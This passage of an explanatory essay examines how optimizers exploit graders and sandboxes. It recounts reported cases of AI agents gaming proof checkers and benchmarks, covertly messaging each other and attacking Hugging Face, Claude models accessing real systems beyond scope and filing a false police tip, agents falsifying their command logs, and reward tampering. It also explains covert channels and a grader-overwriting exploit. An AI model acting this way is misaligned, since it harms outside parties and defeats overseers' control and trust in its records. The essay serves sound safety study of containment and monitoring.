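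Errors in tactics, editors and build tools cannot make a small kernel accept a false theorem, but the kernel itself could have a bug. Separately written checkers reduce this risk, since an invalid proof would have to exploit a flaw in all of them. The checker also has to be protected from the prover. Users in the DeepSeek thread pointed out that a model that writes a whole Lean file could redefine the symbols in a theorem, or run operating-system commands to interfere with the checking program.

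#### A valid proof of the wrong statement

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In a Lean Zulip discussion of benchmark errors (2025), Zhu identified a mistake in the formal version of a MiniF2F problem and reported that DeepSeek's prover had apparently exploited it. Other users found problems with contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can validly derive anything. These are cases of specification gaming, because the checker worked correctly.

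A prover that can edit the theorem can create the same problem. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2026) warned that language models sometimes replace a statement with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the statement and requiring a proof of exactly that statement. Someone still has to check that the copy expresses the original problem.

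### Quantities that cannot change for free

A checker can also look for results that break a known law, which requires no knowledge of the bug behind them. For Sims's swimmers, the rule is

final energy − initial energy ≤ work done by the joints

Even an accurate simulator makes small errors, so the check needs a tolerance, which should apply to the whole run rather than to each step. If the check allows a gain of 0.1% at each step, a creature can gain 82% over 600 steps without triggering it.

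A similar check could have exposed Feldt's overflow. An aircraft of 10,000 kg landing at 50 metres a second has 12.5 million joules of kinetic energy. To stop it within 300 metres, the cable has to exert an average force of about 42,000 newtons, so a simulator that shows the aircraft stopping with no braking force must be wrong. But if the simulated aircraft had kept moving because of the false zero, the energy would have balanced, and only a requirement that the aircraft stop would have caught the failure.

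A check for conservation of momentum would have exposed Sims's creatures that moved by hitting themselves. Programs can be checked similarly, by testing for properties that every correct output must have. For example, a sorted list must contain the same items as the original. A GPU kernel's running time can also be checked against the minimum possible time, since any measurement below that must be wrong.

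These checks cover only the laws that somebody has written down. When the hiders in OpenAI's game pushed a ramp through a wall, the ramp's energy could have been normal. Experts may not think to state a rule until they see a result that breaks it. Lehman and colleagues describe how Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The best layouts scored very well on a standard measure from geology, but an expert dismissed them at a glance as impossible. They were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which the measure did not rule out.

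### Attacking the grader before others do

Designers can also use an optimizer to find the flaws in their own grader. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues published a method that does this with three AI agents. A "hacker" tries to pass a task without solving it. A "fixer" then changes the grading code to block the exploit, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly. The system keeps the change only if the solver passes. The process stops when the hacker fails three times in a row within a round, or after ten rounds.

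Letting the hacker read the grading code for most of the process helped the hacker and fixer cover more exploits, as did letting fixers share repairs between tasks. On KernelBench, the final grader for the task that the researchers examined contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from that task itself.

The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models then attacked the repaired graders without seeing the code. In some attacks they received a description of a published exploit, and in others they had to find their own.

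| Benchmark | Attacker | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, unaided | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided | 39% | 17% |

KernelBench was easier to protect than Terminal Bench. All 100 KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same general grader, so one repair can protect them all, while the 77 Terminal Bench tasks are much more varied. The researchers tested the repaired KernelBench grader on a single task.

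Without these additions, the hacker could not read the code and the fixers did not share repairs, and the process stopped early because the hacker found nothing more. Claude Opus 4.7's unaided success rate on KernelBench was still 61%, the same as at the start, so a weak hacker's failure to find more flaws was not evidence that the grader was secure.

Even the zero success rates should be read with some caution. The attack with published exploits made 133 attempts, and zero successes in that many attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The attackers also got no response from the repaired grader, whereas a model in reinforcement learning receives a reward after every attempt. DeepSeek's prover generated 8,192 proofs in each round of reinforcement learning, so an exploit that works once in a thousand attempts would earn a reward about eight times per round.

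#### Repairs that reject honest work

The KernelBench experiment also showed why the solver is necessary. To save time, the researchers replaced it with a fixed reference solution. That solution did not use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked the function. The final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed, and one more repair raised the acceptance rates to 98% and 92% without letting any attacks through.

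The Terminal Bench experiment used a solver, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, an agent had to debug a program for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. This blocked faked results but also rejected programs that reached a valid answer with a slightly different formula.

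Some flaws can't be fixed in the grading code. One task required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the grader can't check whether the agent overwrote the file first.

### What the defences cost

Ten trials take ten times as long as one. Jakobi could run them because his simulations were so simple that the maze experiment covered more than 17 months of simulated time in about four hours. Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on AI models and ran eight GPUs for roughly 48 hours.

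Designers can save time by giving every candidate a quick test and only the best ones a slow test. If the quick test takes one second and the slow one takes 1,000, testing 100,000 candidates and rechecking the top 100 takes 200,000 seconds, compared with 100 million seconds to give them all the slow test. But the quick test still guides the search, so all 100 finalists may be versions of the same exploit.

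Stricter tests can also prevent discoveries. Jakobi acknowledged that a minimal simulation takes away evolution's ability to use features of the world the designer did not think of, and cited Thompson's hardware as a beautiful example of that ability. Too much variation can stop the search from finding anything. When Jakobi first tried the triangle task with the kind of network earlier researchers had used, repeated runs produced no reliable controller, and he had to change the network and the evolutionary algorithm.

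Repairs only address flaws that someone has found. People came up with all eight published exploits in the Terminal Bench experiment, and some required ideas that current agents tend to miss. In the most successful exploit, the agent leaves a program running in the background that waits for the grading script to appear and then overwrites it. This exploit worked in 87% of attempts before the repairs and 73% afterwards, and two others still worked more than half the time.

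## What this means for sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment meant to confine what a running program can read, change or contact. AI developers use sandboxes so that an agent can run code, or attack a practice target, without affecting anything outside. A sandbox consists of the same kinds of software and hardware as a simulator or a grading program, so the cases so far suggest an argument for trusting it less as AI systems improve:

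1. A sandbox's guarantee holds in a model of the machine.
2. The confined program acts on the real machine.
3. Optimization favours any departure from the model that raises the score.
4. Designers do not know all the departures.
5. So confidence in a sandbox should fall as the optimizer inside it grows stronger.

Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude from their anecdotes that nobody can guarantee the safe deployment of AI systems that get around guardrails in creative ways.

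The argument doesn't settle how far confidence should fall. Let q be the chance that a sandbox has a flaw that could let a program out, and d the chance that the program inside finds and uses such a flaw if one exists. The chance that the sandbox holds is then

1 − q × d

If q is 30%, the sandbox is 99.7% likely to hold against a weak program with a d of 1%, and 73% likely to hold against a strong one with a d of 90%. The likelihood never drops below 70%, however strong the program is, because there is a 70% chance that the sandbox has no flaw to find.

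A sandbox's success at containing weak programs is poor evidence that it will contain strong ones. Suppose we put the chance that a sandbox has an exploitable flaw at 30%, and a weak program has a 0.1% chance per run of finding the flaw if it exists. A hundred runs without an escape should lower our estimate only to about 28%. If an attacker who would find an existing flaw 90% of the time finds nothing, the estimate should drop from 30% to about 4%.

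### Confinement and covert channels

Butler Lampson described the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer could give private data to a service program that somebody else wrote and stop the program from passing the data to anyone else. The obvious ways to leak the data are to write it to a file or send it in a message. The program could also encode the data in its bill, or lock and unlock a file in a pattern while a second program keeps trying to open it. Or it could alternate between heavy computation and waiting, and a second program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in its own speed.

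Lampson called this last kind of path a *covert channel* because nobody intended it to carry information at all. It departs from the intended model, as stray capacitance on a chip does. Designers think of a processor's load as a use of resources, but it can also transmit information.

Noise slows a covert channel without closing it. If the receiver misreads a fraction e of the signals, information theory puts the amount that each yes-or-no signal can carry at

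1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

If 10% of signals are misread, each signal carries 0.53 bits. At 100 signals a second, the channel carries 53 bits a second, enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key in under three seconds.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program, but few useful programs can work that way. His alternative was to let the customer fix in advance everything the program sends into channels that could leak data, for instance by making it run for the same length of time whatever the data. This wastes computing time and requires a list of the channels.

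Engineers often settle for slowing covert channels down. Under US Defense Department criteria from the 1980s, a channel below one bit a second was acceptable in most settings. Such a limit protects large files much better than small secrets, because at one bit a second a gigabyte takes about 250 years to leak and a 128-bit encryption key takes about two minutes.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy surveyed how to build a container for testing an AI system with unknown motives and abilities. They warned that testing itself might be dangerous, because many natural goals would give a capable system reasons to tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something harmful.

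Sandbox designers face a harder problem than Lampson's in one way, because an AI system can devise its own methods while it runs. Their problem is easier if the system runs alone, because a covert channel needs a receiver who knows what to look for. Lampson's program had an accomplice outside, and a lone AI system does not. That advantage disappears when a developer runs thousands of copies of the same model side by side, since the copies could act as receivers for each other.

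### What selection can and cannot find

The first two premises are hardly controversial. The third is too broad, because selection acts only on the score and so does not favor an escape that leaves the score unchanged.

All working circuits give off some electromagnetic radiation, so Thompson's circuit presumably emitted faint signals into the laboratory throughout the run. Its score did not depend on those signals, so there was no selection pressure to strengthen them. The evolved radio picked up signals because doing so raised its score.

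In most of the hardware cases, outside influences leaked in, whereas a sandbox mainly has to stop things from getting out. Selection produced candidates that affected things outside themselves when those effects fed back into their scores, as when a program deleted the answer files or a tic-tac-toe network crashed its opponents. Designers can remove that feedback by grading a copy of the work on a separate machine after the run has ended.

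The outside influences in the hardware cases also came from nearby equipment. Nothing in those circuits represented the laboratory or a way out of it, so these cases are weak evidence about deliberate escape. They are better evidence for the fourth premise, because Layzell had guarded against interference from the mains and still missed several ways that outside influences could reach the circuits.

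A system that pursues goals by reasoning can try to exploit a flaw if it believes that doing so will raise its score, even if it won't. It can also take steps that don't raise its score by themselves, such as obtaining a password it expects to use later.

Selection may still have shaped such a system, because a model rewarded for breaches in some training environments may attempt them in others, including ones where breaches earn no reward. So a narrower version of the third premise is easier to defend, namely that optimization favours departures that raise the score and can also produce agents that look for departures they expect to be useful.

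### Verified isolation

The fourth premise is weakest when somebody has proved the sandbox correct. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues did this in 2009 for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what every other program on a machine can reach. They proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code never behave in a way its mathematical specification rules out. In 2013, Murray and colleagues added a proof that a correctly configured seL4 lets information pass between programs only where the owner's policy allows it.

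Such a proof reduces an open-ended worry to a list of assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, hand-written assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. Later work removed the compiler from the list for some processors. The 2013 proof does not cover timing, so Lampson's signal in the processor's load remains possible.

Sandboxes rely on assumptions about hardware that can be wrong. In 2014, Kim and colleagues reported that repeatedly reading one row of cells in a common type of memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, as it did in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, whose theory of weird machines came up earlier, used this effect to escape Native Client, a sandbox in Google's Chrome browser. Native Client inspected a program's code before running it and relied on memory to keep the code unchanged.

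People found this effect deliberately, so it doesn't show that an optimizer would find it. But it matches the sandbox argument much more closely than the evolved radio does, because a confined program used the physics of a real chip to break a guarantee stated in terms of software.

Verification also does not prevent an owner from granting permissions by mistake. If the policy connects a sandbox to the internet, a verified kernel will carry the traffic. If it lets two sandboxes write to the same shared service, the programs inside can leave each other messages. Both problems occurred in 2026, on systems whose developers reported no such verification.

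### The agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must attack software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

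The incident involved both a permission left open and a substrate flaw. All the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own access to the internet. The service wasn't designed to keep its users apart, so agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install software. This is Lampson's case of a file that one program writes and another reads. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents reached the internet by combining several previously unknown flaws in the package service.

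The agents' apparent goal was to learn how the evaluation scored them. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the target software. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. They hoped records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how this check worked.

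OpenAI had never put that check into its own version. The agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores, so selection on the evaluation score cannot explain the attack. Some agents even risked ruining their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. A search that kept the highest-scoring runs would select against that behaviour.

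OpenAI plausibly suggests that training may have contributed to the incident by reinforcing similar behaviour. It found that agents had already been leaving one another messages during training in May. Attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the incident. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package used an unknown flaw in its testing interface to copy the original, and received a high reward. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose, so this explanation relies on OpenAI's own account.

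Impossible tasks made matters worse, because an agent that cannot pass a task honestly can only cheat or stop. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents' behaviour depended strongly on their circumstances. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few agents refused. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. The chance d in the earlier formula therefore depends on a model's willingness as well as its skill, and either can change without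 the other.

METR's findings have some limits. Its three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of those, agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones. A sandbox's intended model usually also includes the assumption that its log accurately records what happened inside.

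### Claude on real systems

Anthropic had several incidents in the same year, mostly with a simpler cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

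The models' behaviour did not require any part of the sandbox to break. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation that attributes it to two failings. The models may have interpreted signs of a real network in ways that let them keep believing it was simulated, and they were willing to act harmfully to finish a narrow task. The set-up made this more likely, since in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

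Designers can be unaware of their own sandbox's settings as well as of obscure physics. Anthropic had trouble finding out which evaluations had been connected to the internet. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident turned up among them. It also ran a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, using an automated first stage to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as severe.

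AISI, the British institute, deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations. That is 21% of runs, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

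Other cases arose outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing the limits of its web tool. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and these behaviours were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

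One of the forms was a tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site saying it might have information. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic says most of the behaviours it reported are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Submitting the police tip required no technical flaw, because the form was open to anyone.

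| Incident | Flaw in the containment | Access left open | Apparent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Yes, in the package service | Yes, a service that all the agents shared | Learn how the scoring worked |
| Four Claude evaluations | None needed | Yes, by mistake | Finish a hacking exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | None needed | Yes, on purpose | Finish a hacking exercise |
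| Claude on other real websites | In some cases, a gap in the limits on a web tool | Yes | Finish the assigned task |

Only the OpenAI incident closely fits the sandbox argument as stated, and even there the unknown flaws were in ordinary software. The reports describe no breach that used stray physical effects. Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach something outside. It did find that models had used various configuration mistakes, none of which led to harm beyond the sandbox. The table includes only incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI noticed and chose to publish, so it doesn't show how common each kind of breach is. But for now, a developer worried about containment probably has more to gain from checking permissions and shared services than from shielding the room.

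A system's capability still matters when its sandbox has a flaw. A program that can't plan an attack would have done little with an internet connection it wasn't supposed to have.

### Does rewarded cheating lead to escapes?

OpenAI and Anthropic suspect that exploits learned in training contributed to their incidents. Anthropic tested this by training a large Claude model on 80 real reinforcement-learning environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. The company then tested the model in simulations of the summer's incidents, with another language model acting as the computer systems.

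The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, both internal and belonging to outside companies. It would also tamper with its own reward function. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less, and so did the same model before this training. The before-and-after comparison is fairly good evidence that the training caused the increase, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary training, where exploitable environments make up only part of the mix. When Anthropic froze its environments for about a month in the spring of 2026 to check them, it flagged over 10% for problems including exploits, broken tasks and bad configurations.

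If this result holds up, a flaw in a training grader can weaken a sandbox even if the two share no code. When the grader rewards an exploit, the model learns to look for exploits, and d rises for every sandbox the model later enters.

### How the developers responded

Some changes aim to lower q. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls intended to stop one compromised service from opening a route to the internet or to other internal systems. It also continually uses its own models to attack these boundaries. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking evaluations to stronger isolation, and later cut live web access for all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Cutting web access is close to Lampson's total isolation and has the same drawback, since evaluators can't use those tests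 to see how an agent behaves on the live web.

Other changes aim to lower d. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge has a solution. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A claim that turns out to be false can lead a model to doubt that anything it encounters is real, while an instruction still applies after a configuration mistake.

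A third group of measures limits the damage after a breach has begun. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an apparent attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools for its stronger models. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what had happened. Detection was only one weakness. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July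 did not know what it meant.

Anthropic also recommends that evaluators first let the model under test attack the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This tests the sandbox against the same optimizer it has to contain. Anthropic advises testing at length because some evaluations involve thousands of runs, and over that many runs a model could find a rare way out that a few trial attacks would probably miss.
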